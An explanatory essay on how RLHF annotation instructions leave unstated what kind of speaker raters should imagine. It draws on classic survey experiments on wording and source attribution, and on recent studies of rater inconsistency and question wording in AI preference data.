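# How Annotation Instructions Set the Imagined Speaker in Human Feedback Data

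## What is an imagined speaker, and why does rating a reply require one?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgments of its output. Before this stage, the model has only learned to predict which words are likely to come next, based on a very large body of human writing, some of which is rude, biased or harmful. Developers therefore pay people to compare the model's replies, then use the comparisons to train it towards the replies people prefer. The people comparing replies work from written guidance called annotation instructions, which may define a good reply at some length without specifying what kind of speaker is supposed to be giving it.

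### From a choice between replies to a trained model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the process into four steps. First, people rank several outputs by some criterion, such as which is less harmful. Second, if more than one person has ranked the same outputs, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority. Third, they use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score any reply. Fourth, they train the language model further so that it tends to produce higher-scoring replies. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but they still start from the same human judgments.

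To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and showed them prompts that came mostly from its own customers (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine replies, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. The researchers then trained the reward model on the pairs from about 33,000 prompts.

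A person who makes such comparisons is a rater. A language model can also make them by following a written prompt, and its judgments are called AI feedback. A preference label records that a rater judged one reply better than another. As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, the chosen reply is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternatives on the screen. The label also doesn't include the rater's reasons.

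### Two replies about a hike

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they just got back from a hike and asks whether it likes mountains. The model produces two replies, and a rater has to choose between them. Reply A is "I love them! My brother and I used to camp above the tree line every summer." Reply B is "I'm an AI, so I've never been up one. Which route did you take?"

If the speaker is a person, A is much better, because it answers the question and offers something in return, whereas B would be a lie or an odd joke. If the speaker is a machine, A is false, since the machine has no brother and has never camped, while B is true and also asks a sensible question. Only the referent of "I" differs between the two cases, so a rater instructed to judge whether replies are truthful must decide who is speaking before judging either one.

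Gros, Li and Yu (2022), in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, built a survey around sentences of this sort. They showed American crowd workers short exchanges in which "Robot R" had the second turn, and asked whether R could truthfully give that response. Then they asked the same people to rate the response as if a human had given it. One source was a set of one-sentence personal descriptions that researchers use to give chat systems a character, and the raters judged about half of those sentences impossible for a machine. Each sentence had only four or so raters, so the result for any single one is rough. The design matters more here, because it made people answer separately for each speaker. An ordinary rating task collects one answer, and the rater has to choose which speaker it applies to.

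A rater needs to imagine a speaker only when the truth or fitness of a reply depends on who is speaking. Many replies hardly do. A corrected line of code works or fails whoever offers it. In the InstructGPT data, only 8.4% of prompts counted as chat, while 45.6% were requests to generate text, such as a story about a bear who goes to the beach, and the "I" in a story belongs to a character. The speaker matters for first-person facts, and also for how warm a reply may be, whether it should volunteer an opinion, and how firmly it should give medical advice. People may well expect different things in these respects from a friend, a paid employee and a program. A speaker norm is a standard for what a given sort of speaker may or should say.

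### The imagined speaker

The imagined speaker is the kind of speaker whose standards a rater applies to a reply. It may differ from who or what the rater believes wrote the reply. The rater may not be aware of it, and it may change from one reply to the next.

In "Footing", an essay in *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) argued that the everyday word "speaker" covers three functions. The animator produces the sounds, the author selects the sentiments and the wording, and the principal is the one whose position the words establish and who is committed to what they say. In ordinary talk one person does all three, but the functions are split between people when someone reads out a deposition or interprets a politician's speech that a speechwriter composed. The principal is a person "active in some particular social identity or role", not just a body or a mind, and the same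 individual can switch roles in mid-conversation, as committee members do when they speak of changing hats.

The first two of Goffman's roles are easy to fill for a chatbot's reply, at least in a thin sense, because software puts the words on the screen and a model selected them. The principal is harder to identify, since nobody in particular is committed to the claim of having camped with a brother. A rater who wants to judge the sentence has to put someone in that role, which could be the company, the program itself, or a helpful person who doesn't exist. The imagined speaker is roughly the principal that a rater supplies, though the fit is loose because Goffman was writing about people.

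Real chatbot replies can lead readers to imagine a speaker. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) examines a conversation from about early 2025 in which a writer, Guinzburg, asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked how it would know which were strongest, ChatGPT answered that it would know "by reading them, the same way an editor or agent would". According to the paper, this answer is most naturally read as describing the speaker's own engagement with the essays and its own taste. If a rater had compared it with a plainer answer about matching patterns in text, the choice would have depended heavily on whether the rater was picturing an editor.

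### Four things to keep apart

Authorship and standards are the easiest pair to confuse. A rater may know that a model wrote a reply and still hold it to the standards of a human employee. The instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations come close to requiring this. They refer to "model outputs", so a rater who read them knew that a model wrote the text. Yet for borderline cases they tell the rater to ask which output they would rather receive from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you". A customer assistant could be software, but the "who" suggests a person. A rater following that rule could fairly prefer the camping story, since a friendly member of staff might mention something like that.

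Whether raters default to human standards without any such prompting is less clear. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* summarises early experiments in which people were polite to computers and returned favours to them, even though they knew they were dealing with machines. But when Heyselaar (2023) directly replicated the original study in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, participants no longer treated desktop computers as if they were human. She suggests that the effect may hold only for technology that is still emerging. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will apply human social rules to chatbots because chatbots are still emerging, but the older experiments can't settle whether they do.

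Raters can also prefer one answer without knowing who wrote it. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), researchers gave 100 university students pairs of answers to questions from an online platform, one from a model and one from a real user, without telling them which was which. For each pair, the students chose the answer that looked more like a real user's and, separately, the one they would prefer to like or endorse. The researchers told them to treat these as different judgments, which makes sense only if a rater can prefer the answer that looks less like a real user's.

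A rater's choice may also depend on what they believe the ratings are for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. They told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. Across five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, people who thought they were training an AI changed their choices to teach it fairness, even when they stood to gain nothing from the training. A follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), again found that people in the training role refused unfair offers they could have taken for the money. Splitting a few dollars is very different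 from comparing paragraphs, but the stated purpose changed people's behaviour even though the offers were the same. A rater might likewise pick reply B because it seems a good habit to teach a machine, while privately finding A the nicer answer.

Raters also judge a reply from some listener's point of view. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer what the user who wrote the prompt wanted, and acknowledged that the contractors could guess wrong. Other researchers have specified the listener. Raters for *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) had to choose the reply that a particular famous person would like more. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) used GPT-4 as a rater and prompted it to judge how likely "an extremely critical user" is to be completely satisfied with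 a "chatbot response", which specifies both the listener and the author. A rater can take on any of these listeners' points of view and still not know who is supposed to be speaking. The hiker might be delighted by A while believing that a person wrote it, and feel cheated on learning otherwise.

Coyne asks a related question about whose verdict the label should express. Raters may be extending the designers' judgments to new cases, providing evidence about some fact or about the community's views, or deciding with some authority of their own. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) similarly distinguishes guidelines that invite raters' own beliefs from guidelines that set one belief for everyone to apply. Neither distinction determines which reply in the hiking pair a rater should choose. A contractor who tries to make the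 choice OpenAI's researchers would make still has to guess whether they want a companionable character or a program that is open about what it is.

Coyne thinks that vague instructions leave raters unsure which standard to apply, and that this may partly explain why they so often disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues consider quite high for such a complex task. All 19 contractors who answered a satisfaction survey also said that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. This is evidence that the raters didn't feel lost, but it is much weaker evidence that they imagined the same speaker, because a rater who fills in a speaker without noticing will also find the task clear.

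### Three kinds of instruction

An instruction can name an AI as the speaker, name a human role, or leave the speaker unnamed. For the hiking pair, "Which reply is better from an AI system?" favours B. "Which reply would you rather get from a friendly guide at the trailhead?" favours A, and B would make almost no sense coming from the guide. With an unnamed-speaker instruction such as "Which reply is better?", a sensible person could choose either.

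Actual instructions do not always fit under one heading. The InstructGPT guidance mostly speaks of "text outputs" and mentions the customer assistant only for close calls. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) told its raters that they would "rate an AI model's responses", but left the decision to their own judgment and preference. It also warned them that AI responses are often repetitive in a way that is "not natural", without specifying whether this meant unnatural for a person or for an AI. Naming a machine as the author does not by itself tell raters to hold the reply to a machine's standards. For *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2024), researchers told raters only that the replies belonged to an interaction with a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa. Some raters found the task too open-ended, and the researchers added a list of criteria.

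### The claim under test

Put together, these pieces make a causal claim with three steps:

1. The instructions affect which speaker a rater imagines.
2. The imagined speaker affects which reply the rater prefers.
3. The preference labels affect how the trained model talks.

The third step is almost certainly true in general, since developers collect labels in order to change how models talk. It is still unclear whether differences due to the imagined speaker survive when developers pool labels from many raters, because the reward model receives the prompt, the replies and the choice, but no record of whom each rater had in mind. The second step is easy to believe for brothers and campsites but less certain in other cases. Researchers use the term "value fork" for a case in which people judge that a human and an AI in the same situation should act differently, and not every situation produces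 one. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) found no significant difference between the moral standards people applied to a repairman and to a repair robot, though judgments shifted when the description made the robot's human designers visible.

The first step may be the hardest to check from outside. Lambert notes that nobody has studied well how small changes in a rating interface affect how people use it, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues more broadly that the field keeps refining how it processes feedback without asking whether the feedback contains what everyone assumes. Leaving the speaker unstated is one way the feedback could fall short, because two raters with identical tastes could imagine different speakers and give opposite labels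 for the hiking pair. The data would then show a difference in preference.

To isolate the effect of the imagined speaker, researchers have to tell all raters the same thing about where the text came from and how their answers will be used. If one group reads "a response" and another reads "an AI's response", the second group has learned something about authorship. It may also infer that its answers will train a machine, a belief that was enough to change behaviour in the ultimatum game. A difference between the two groups' labels would therefore not be enough to show that the imagined speaker caused it.

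## What does survey research show about wording, context and the source of a statement?

Survey researchers have long measured how much answers depend on the way a question is asked. Their standard tool is the split-ballot experiment, in which they randomly divide respondents into groups and give each group a different version of a question. Random division makes the groups alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the version. A framing effect is a difference caused by changing the wording or presentation but not the matter asked about. It can be hard to tell whether the matter has stayed the same, and psychologists were already arguing about that in the 1940s.

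### Lorge's quotations

The closest parallel to an imagined speaker comes from a study that the psychologist Irving Lorge ran in 1934. Asch (1948) re-examined it in *The Doctrine of Suggestion, Prestige and Imitation in Social Psychology*, using figures that Lorge had not published. The participants were 99 unemployed adults doing relief work for New York City. Lorge first asked them how much they respected the political opinions of various public figures, newspapers and organisations. They then rated their agreement with 50 short quotations on a five-point scale. Each quotation had two names under it, and participants had to pick the real author. Two weeks to a month later, they rated the quotations again with only the real author's name attached. Participants who had guessed wrong therefore rated the same words twice, attributing them to a different author each time.

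One quotation, by John Adams, held that people with and without property "have ever formed two distinct classes". Adams and Karl Marx were listed under it as possible authors, and 75 of the participants chose Marx.

Lorge found that participants tended to agree more with a quotation when they had more respect for its author. When they rated the real author four steps higher than the one they had guessed, their agreement rose by an average of 0.96 of a step. When they respected the real author less than the one they had guessed, their agreement fell by an average of only 0.13 to 0.30 of a step. Lorge concluded that an author's prestige raises or lowers the rating of a quotation regardless of its merit.

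Asch thought the effect was weak. He looked at 583 cases in which a participant respected the guessed author and the real author equally, so that prestige couldn't explain any change in the rating. Half of these ratings changed anyway. When respect for the two authors did differ, ratings very often stayed the same, and some moved in the opposite direction from what prestige would predict. The 583 cases are not a perfect baseline, because a participant can respect two authors equally even if they stand for different things. Six participants gave the novelist Victor Hugo and the Louisiana politician Huey Long the same respect rating, but a remark about the poor would hardly mean the same thing coming from both.

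The averages also concealed large differences between quotations. For each one, Lorge had calculated the correlation between changes in agreement and changes in respect for the author. It was 0.71 for a passage conceding that workers in some countries might reach their revolution peacefully, where the names were Marx and the American politician William Jennings Bryan. It was 0.01 for a passage by the communist leader Earl Browder that attacked a "small parasitic capitalistic class". Asch's explanation, that the author's name may change the meaning of an ambiguous statement much more than that of a definite one, is plausible, though he compared only three quotations from each end of the range. The design also favoured ambiguous quotations, because the author changed only for participants who had guessed wrong, and fewer did so when the quotation made its source obvious.

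### A new author or a new statement

Asch mainly objected that Lorge had assumed participants were judging the same thing twice. He thought the new name changed what they took the words to mean, which made it "a change in the object of judgment". He gave college students a passage by Eric Johnston, the president of the US Chamber of Commerce, which said that the old style of capitalism was gone forever, and asked them to explain in their own words what it meant. Some students saw Johnston's name on the passage, and others saw that of Harry Bridges, a union leader. Those who saw Bridges's name read it as an account of what labour had won and would defend, while those who saw Johnston's read it as a businessman's case for a more enlightened capitalism. Six of 35 students rejected Johnston as the author, and nobody rejected Bridges.

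These answers are good evidence that the students understood the passage differently, but weaker evidence about why ratings change, because Asch was collecting interpretations here, not measuring agreement. He also disputed only that Lorge had observed a plain prestige effect, not that such effects exist.

Which of them was right matters in practice. If a speaker's name only raises or lowers how much raters like a reply, then the reply has a value of its own, and developers could get closer to it by hiding the name or correcting for the bias. But if the speaker is part of what the reply means, then the reply has no value independent of a speaker, and raters who aren't shown a name will each imagine a speaker. Asch's account fits the camping story from the hiking example almost by definition, since who "my brother" refers to depends on the speaker. It fits warmth less obviously, because a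 rater could understand "I'm so sorry for your loss" the same way from a nurse and from a program, but like it less from the program.

An experiment on literary taste is also hard to reconcile with Asch's view. In *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception*, Sherif (1935) asked American students to rank sixteen well-known authors, and a month later to rank sixteen short passages, each with one of those authors' names under it. Robert Louis Stevenson had written all the passages. Among participants who made no special effort to ignore the names, the average correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.30 to 0.53 across groups. Among those who ignored the names or tried to, it ranged from −0.30 to 0.04. Sherif got similar results in Turkey with Turkish authors. It's hard to see how the name "Kipling" rather than "Hawthorne" would change the meaning of three or four lines of description.

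Asch therefore suggested that the students in Sherif's study may have stopped asking which passages they liked and started asking, "Which of these am I expected to like and dislike?" Sherif had deliberately chosen passages of about equal quality, so the students had no real basis for a ranking, yet they trusted the experimenter and didn't want to look foolish. Asch admitted that this explanation was a guess. He raised the same suspicion in *Opinion and social pressure* (1955), where he wondered whether people in such studies had changed their opinions at all or had only given the answers they thought good subjects should give.

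### What survived replication

Changing a single verb can change answers too. In a study reported in 1941, Rugg asked some Americans whether the United States should allow speeches against democracy and others whether it should forbid them. In the first group, 62% said it should not allow them, but only 46% of the second group said it should forbid them. The two answers amount to the same policy, but "forbid" probably sounds harsher, and some people who would withhold permission may not want to endorse a ban.

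Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that was expected to kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and the other group read that 400 people would die under it. The second programme was a gamble, with a one-third chance that everyone would live and a two-thirds chance that everyone would die. The options were numerically identical in both versions, yet people tended to choose the certain outcome when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. Asch might have asked whether the two groups understood the options differently, since a reader could take "will save 200 people" to mean at least 200. Because his explanation can be applied to nearly any framing effect, it is weak unless researchers check how respondents interpreted the question.

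Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated both experiments, along with a version of Lorge's and several others, on 6,344 people in 36 separate samples. They reported the size of each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in units of the typical spread of answers.

| What differed between the groups | Original d | Replication d | Samples with a significant effect in the expected direction |
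|---|---|---|---|
| "Forbid" or "allow" | 0.65 | 1.96 | 97% |
| Lives saved or deaths | 1.13 | 0.60 | 86% |
| Range of answers offered about television | 0.50 | 0.49 | 67% |
| Name attached to a quotation | not available | 0.32 | 47% |
| Order of two questions about reporters | 0.16 | 0.30 | 36% |
| Flags in photographs | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0% |
| Banknotes behind the text | 0.80 | −0.02 | 3% |

Klein and colleagues asked people how far they agreed that "a little rebellion, now and then, is a good thing", attributing the line to either George Washington or Osama bin Laden. Americans regard the two men very differently, but the effect was modest. A d of 0.32 means that if one person were drawn at random from each group, the one who saw Washington's name would agree more about 59% of the time, against 50% if the name made no difference. The effect was stronger in the American samples. It was statistically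 significant in fewer than half of all the samples, but a typical sample had only about 100 people, too few to detect an effect of this size reliably. The test also used only one quotation, in which "rebellion" could suggest 1776 or a terrorist attack depending on the name beneath it. Asch's comparison suggests that the name might not have changed people's agreement with a less ambiguous sentence at all.

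The question about reporters shows that an earlier item can affect answers to a later one. In the original 1950 study, Americans were more willing to let communist reporters into the United States if they had first answered whether communist countries should let American reporters in. They presumably felt some pressure to be consistent after claiming the right for their own side. The American version of the replication asked about North Korea. A person who judges a series of items could similarly apply a standard from an earlier item to later ones, though this experiment used only one pair of questions.

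The last two effects in the table did not appear. In one test, participants estimated the time of day in four photographs, then answered questions on subjects such as abortion and gun control. For half of the participants, two of the photographs contained an American flag. The flags did not make Americans' answers more conservative. In the other test, a faint picture of hundred-dollar bills behind the text did not make people more favourable towards the existing social system. So not every incidental detail changes people's answers.

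Klein and colleagues concluded that the size of an effect depended far more on which effect they were studying than on who took part or where. This is reassuring about the findings that replicated, but it also means the 0.32 for quotations is not an estimate of how much an imagined speaker would influence a rater's choice between two chatbot replies.

### Answering a questionnaire as if someone had asked

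Two groups reported their daily television viewing on different scales. One scale ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a ...". More people reported watching for over two and a half hours when they had the second scale. This needs explaining, because people ought to know roughly how much they watch.

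Norbert Schwarz, one of the psychologists behind that experiment, explains such results by treating a questionnaire as a conversation. Listeners assume that a speaker is being cooperative, so they expect what they are told to be relevant, to contain the information they need and not to repeat what they already know. Respondents bring this assumption to a questionnaire. When a question leaves something open, they usually can't ask what the researcher meant, so they treat whatever else is on the page as a deliberate hint. Someone who isn't sure how much television they watch may assume that the middle of the scale is the normal amount, then choose an answer by deciding whether they watch more or less than other people. The researcher can't tell from the answer that the scale influenced it.

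Schwarz (1993), in *Judgment in a Social Context*, uses the same reasoning to explain several other odd results. People will give opinions on issues that researchers have invented, perhaps because they assume the question is serious and look for something it could refer to. Children may change a correct answer when an experimenter repeats a question, since adults don't normally ask twice unless the first answer was wrong or something has changed. People who have just described their marriage may leave it out when next asked about their life as a whole, because they have already covered it. Schaeffer and Presser (2003), in a review of research on survey questions, likewise note that people filling in a form alone may interpret it through conventions they learned in other social settings.

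Respondents can also adapt their answers to who is asking. In *Telling what they want to know* (1999), Norenzayan and Schwarz asked college students to explain cases of mass murder. The questionnaire identified the researcher as either a social scientist or a personality psychologist. Students gave more weight to circumstances for the social scientist and to the killer's character for the personality psychologist. They could have been sincere, since a killing has many causes and it's sensible to mention the ones the listener studies. The study is fairly strong evidence that people use a line identifying the researcher to fill gaps in a question. It is only indirect evidence about imagined speakers, because it varied who received the explanation. In a rating task, the corresponding cue would be the company that wants the labels, not whoever is supposed to be speaking in the reply.

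The usual strength of such effects is still disputed. In *Self-reports* (1999), a later review, Schwarz argues that wording, format and context strongly influence what people report. According to the blog Replication Index, Schwarz and his colleague Fritz Strack relied on weak evidence and left out contradictory findings when they applied this view to questions about life satisfaction. That criticism concerns one body of work, and the television effect replicated at almost exactly its original size. The mechanism is probably real, but it may not be powerful every time a question leaves something unclear. Even the failed experiments with flags and banknotes fit the account quite well, because hardly anyone would think a researcher had included a flag in a photograph to clarify a question about gun control.

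### People with no settled opinion

Gaps of this kind matter more because respondents often lack firm views. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies two older lines of research to preference labels. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when the same people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were close to random. He inferred that many of them had no opinion to report. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the distribution of answers can change dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

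The psychologist Paul Slovic described a less extreme condition, in which people care about the matter but have never worked out a preference. When asked, they construct one from whichever considerations come to mind. One sign of this is that a person may choose A over B in a direct comparison but give B the higher score when rating each on a scale. The constructed preference reflects things the person cares about, but a different cue would have brought different considerations to mind, and perhaps led to a different choice. For the hiker's question about mountains, a rater might care about both friendliness and truthfulness but never have had to decide which should take priority when a machine is speaking.

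Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish both conditions from a third problem, in which people have firm preferences but interpret the criterion differently. For example, one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may give the same answer every time, so repeating questions to find unreliable raters will not reveal the difference. Imagined speakers could cause the same problem, because a rater who always pictures a person and one who always pictures a program would both look reliable.

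### From respondents to raters

Some differences between raters and survey respondents should make raters harder to sway. Raters compare two texts, which is a more concrete task than giving an opinion on free speech. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many such comparisons involve clear differences in quality, and that raters probably have stable preferences about those. Asch, who analysed Lorge's quotations, similarly thought that statements people rated at the very ends of the scale were the least likely to shift when the author changed. Choosing between working and broken code is a clear-cut comparison of this kind, but judging replies that offer sympathy or a personal detail is more like rating the ambiguous quotations.

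Raters may also get training, and they judge many replies, whereas a survey respondent answers a question once. Practice could reduce guesswork if someone corrects the guesses, but otherwise it may only make each rater's guess habitual. Many rating tasks offer no way to decline, so a rater without a preference still has to produce a label. Some of these differences could weaken the effects found in surveys and others could strengthen them, and only tests on ratings of AI outputs can show how large the effects are there.

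The conversational account predicts that when an instruction names no speaker, as in "Which reply is better?", raters will assume it contains what they need, so most of them won't notice the omission. Where the choice depends on the speaker, they will infer one from cues such as the company's name, the word "assistant", a chat window or the replies they have just judged. The reply itself is also a cue, because "my brother and I" suggests a person and "I'm an AI" suggests a program. When every rater sees the same strong cue, they may all imagine the same speaker, and the omission will do little harm. When the cues are weaker, the imagined speaker depends more on the individual rater. Someone who has spent years answering customers' calls may picture a colleague, while someone who uses chatbots every day may picture a chatbot. The account doesn't predict which will be more common.

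## Do wording and context change how people rate AI outputs?

People rate AI outputs differently depending on the wording of the item, the question, the rating format and the stated purpose of the task. The evidence is thinner than for ordinary surveys, because most of the experiments are small and the most striking figure has little to do with wording. None of the researchers asked people to judge the same reply as coming from different kinds of speaker. The results show that preference labels depend on how researchers collect them. An unnamed speaker could not affect the labels otherwise, but the results don't show that one does.

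### Rating the same reply twice

The simplest check is whether a person gives the same reply the same score twice. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeats in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which the same rater scored identical replies to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, with an average gap of 35 points. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

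The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to non-attitudes. Most of these were greetings or thanks, for which they could imagine no real preference. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences. For example, a rater scored a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These are interpretations, since nobody asked the raters what they were thinking. The person who rated the greeting may instead have applied a different standard each time, giving it 100 when looking for faults and 50 when looking for merit.

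The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases can't show how common the problem is. In a wider count, ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs of very similar prompts, or about 20%. But only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical replies. In the other 71, the replies differed and may have deserved different scores.

### Rewording the item

Ghafouri and colleagues also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers searched for prompts with similar meanings. They found seven pairs and judged three of the pairs equivalent.

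| Subject of the two prompts | People who rated both | Average for first wording | Average for second wording | People whose ratings differed by over 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 90 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 91 | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The average rating changed substantially only for the reactor. For the app, more than a fifth of people changed their ratings by over 30 points, but the changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out, so the new wording had no consistent effect. Some people may have read the two prompts differently, while others might have changed their ratings even if the wording had stayed the same. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed people to rate an identical prompt twice. Asch had a rough baseline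 of this kind when he re-examined Lorge's quotations.

The reactor prompts may not have been equivalent. One is a request for a way to override the boron controls "to rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", and the other is for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing the automatic shutdown. A single researcher judged them to be the same request, and one rater scored them 100 and 0. Someone who knows little about reactors could reasonably think that maximising power sounds like an engineer's job and ignoring alarms sounds like sabotage. Asch's objection to Lorge applies here too, because the new wording may have changed what people thought they were judging.

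The researchers then ran their own small survey, with 15 participants and two pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. Across the two pairs, the average rating shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, but the shift was statistically significant for only one pair (p = 0.025). Two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more. Their ratings must have changed by far more than that to bring the average shift up to 17.7, so the result may depend heavily on them.

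Two pairs can show, at most, that rewording sometimes matters. They can't show how often, because a third pair might give the same result as either of the first two. They also can't show which kinds of rewording matter, because the wordings in each pair differ by several words.

All of these pairs reword what people rate, whereas an instruction about the speaker would reword the request to rate it. The survey materials include one pair that rewords the request. Both versions show the same reply about helping elderly parents, but one asks "How much do you like this answer?" and the other asks "How much do you prefer this response?" Ghafouri and colleagues report no result for that comparison.

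### Removing the least consistent raters

According to the paper's abstract, filtering out the most inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. The analysis compares groups of people without varying the wording, so these figures don't measure how much wording matters.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater, they measured how much the ratings varied within a theme and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings of, say, privacy prompts vary about as much as their ratings of randomly chosen prompts. They then split the raters at the median. The more consistent half rated content 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half.

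That is the gap between the halves, so if they are equal in size, removing the less consistent half raises the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The ratio is also an imperfect measure of unreliability, because two prompts about privacy can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A careful rater who notices the difference will give more scattered ratings than one who treats every privacy prompt alike.

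Ghafouri and colleagues simulated a project with only five raters per prompt and used the majority view to label each prompt as harmful or not. Drawing the five from the consistent half of raters flipped 17 labels compared with drawing them from everyone, and drawing them from the inconsistent half flipped 11. With so few raters, the choice of people clearly matters. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model.

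They also found that age, education, politics and other personal characteristics predicted very little of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily screen for it when hiring raters. Yet most raters varied less within themes than chance would predict, which suggests that they had fairly stable views about many kinds of harm.

### Changing only the question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) changed the question but kept the items the same. Participants first learned the rules of a driving game in which a van loses points as it moves around a grid, can pick up coins, and earns a large reward for reaching its destination. They then chose between two short routes at a time.

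The researchers wanted to know which preference model people were following. A preference model is a mathematical assumption about how people make such choices. Under the partial return model, people add up the points the van scores along each route and tend to choose the higher total. Under the regret model, they consider how much each route lowers the best total the van could have achieved from its starting point, and tend to choose the route that lowers it less. Suppose one route collects a coin but leads away from the destination, while the other collects nothing but heads straight for it. The partial return model predicts that people will tend to choose the first route, while the regret model predicts the second.

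Each group of nine people saw one version of the question. With "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return model correctly predicted 54.8% of choices and the regret model 69.9%. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" raised the partial return model's accuracy to 65.2%, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.016). The question "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to encourage choices based on regret, but the regret model's accuracy was 68.7%, about the same as with the first question. People seem to have been judging the driver's decisions already, so that wording made little difference.

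The p-value overstates the evidence for the first effect because the test treats more than 430 choices in each group as independent. Only nine people made those choices, and one person's choices tend to resemble each other. Judging "immediate outcomes" is also a different task from saying which option you "prefer", so this isn't a framing effect in the strict sense. That makes it a better parallel for the imagined speaker, since an instruction that names a speaker would also tell raters which standard to apply.

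A follow-up experiment had ten people per group and added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. Neither new question significantly moved choices towards the intended model. The researchers expected "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider how well placed the van ended up, including any luck in the tunnels. Instead, it moved choices significantly towards the regret model, in which people judge the decisions.

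They had chosen the questions for the original experiment by proposing candidates and voting on them. One question that lost the vote, and was never tested, was "Which path is more likely to be taken by an expert?" It would have asked participants to picture a particular kind of driver, much as a rating instruction might ask raters to picture a particular kind of speaker. This would have been the closest match to an imagined speaker in any of these studies.

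Training had a larger effect than rewording. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught other participants to calculate either partial return or regret, gave them practice with feedback, and then asked directly which route scored higher on that measure. With ten people per group, the partial return model's accuracy rose from 53.7% to 75.5%, and the regret model's from 68.8% to 75.4%. Those who learned the partial return rule followed it fairly well, even though they rated their agreement with it at only 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for regret. People can evidently apply a standard they don't fully agree with, so a developer who wants raters to judge replies by the norms for an AI may be able to teach them to, though a single line in the question might not be enough.

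Because the researchers had set the points in the driving game themselves, they could calculate which route each standard favoured and check it against people's choices. Nobody can calculate the correct amount of warmth for a chatbot's reply about a hike. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also point out that most feedback for language models concerns single replies, where the differences between their preference models largely disappear. The percentages therefore don't carry over to chatbots, though the general finding that a few words in the question can change the labels more plausibly does. The researchers found that the wording also changed how well a reward function learned from those labels.

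### One reply at a time, or two side by side

The format of a rating task can matter as well as its wording. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge two possible chatbot replies for each of 720 conversations from a public Anthropic dataset. The same students judged the same replies in two formats at different times. In one, they scored each reply separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both replies and chose the better one or said they had no preference. The researchers asked them to judge "quality" and deliberately left the word undefined.

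When a student scores two replies separately, one usually gets a higher score, which implies a preference for it. This implied preference matched the student's direct choice 60% of the time. In another 28% of cases, the student had a preference in one format but not in the other. In the remaining 12%, the student chose the reply they had scored lower. Slovic linked reversals like these to constructed preferences.

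Two different students using the side-by-side format made the same choice 59% of the time, about as often as a single student made the same choice in both formats. The difference is larger on kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.50 for the same student across formats and 0.40 for different students using the side-by-side format.

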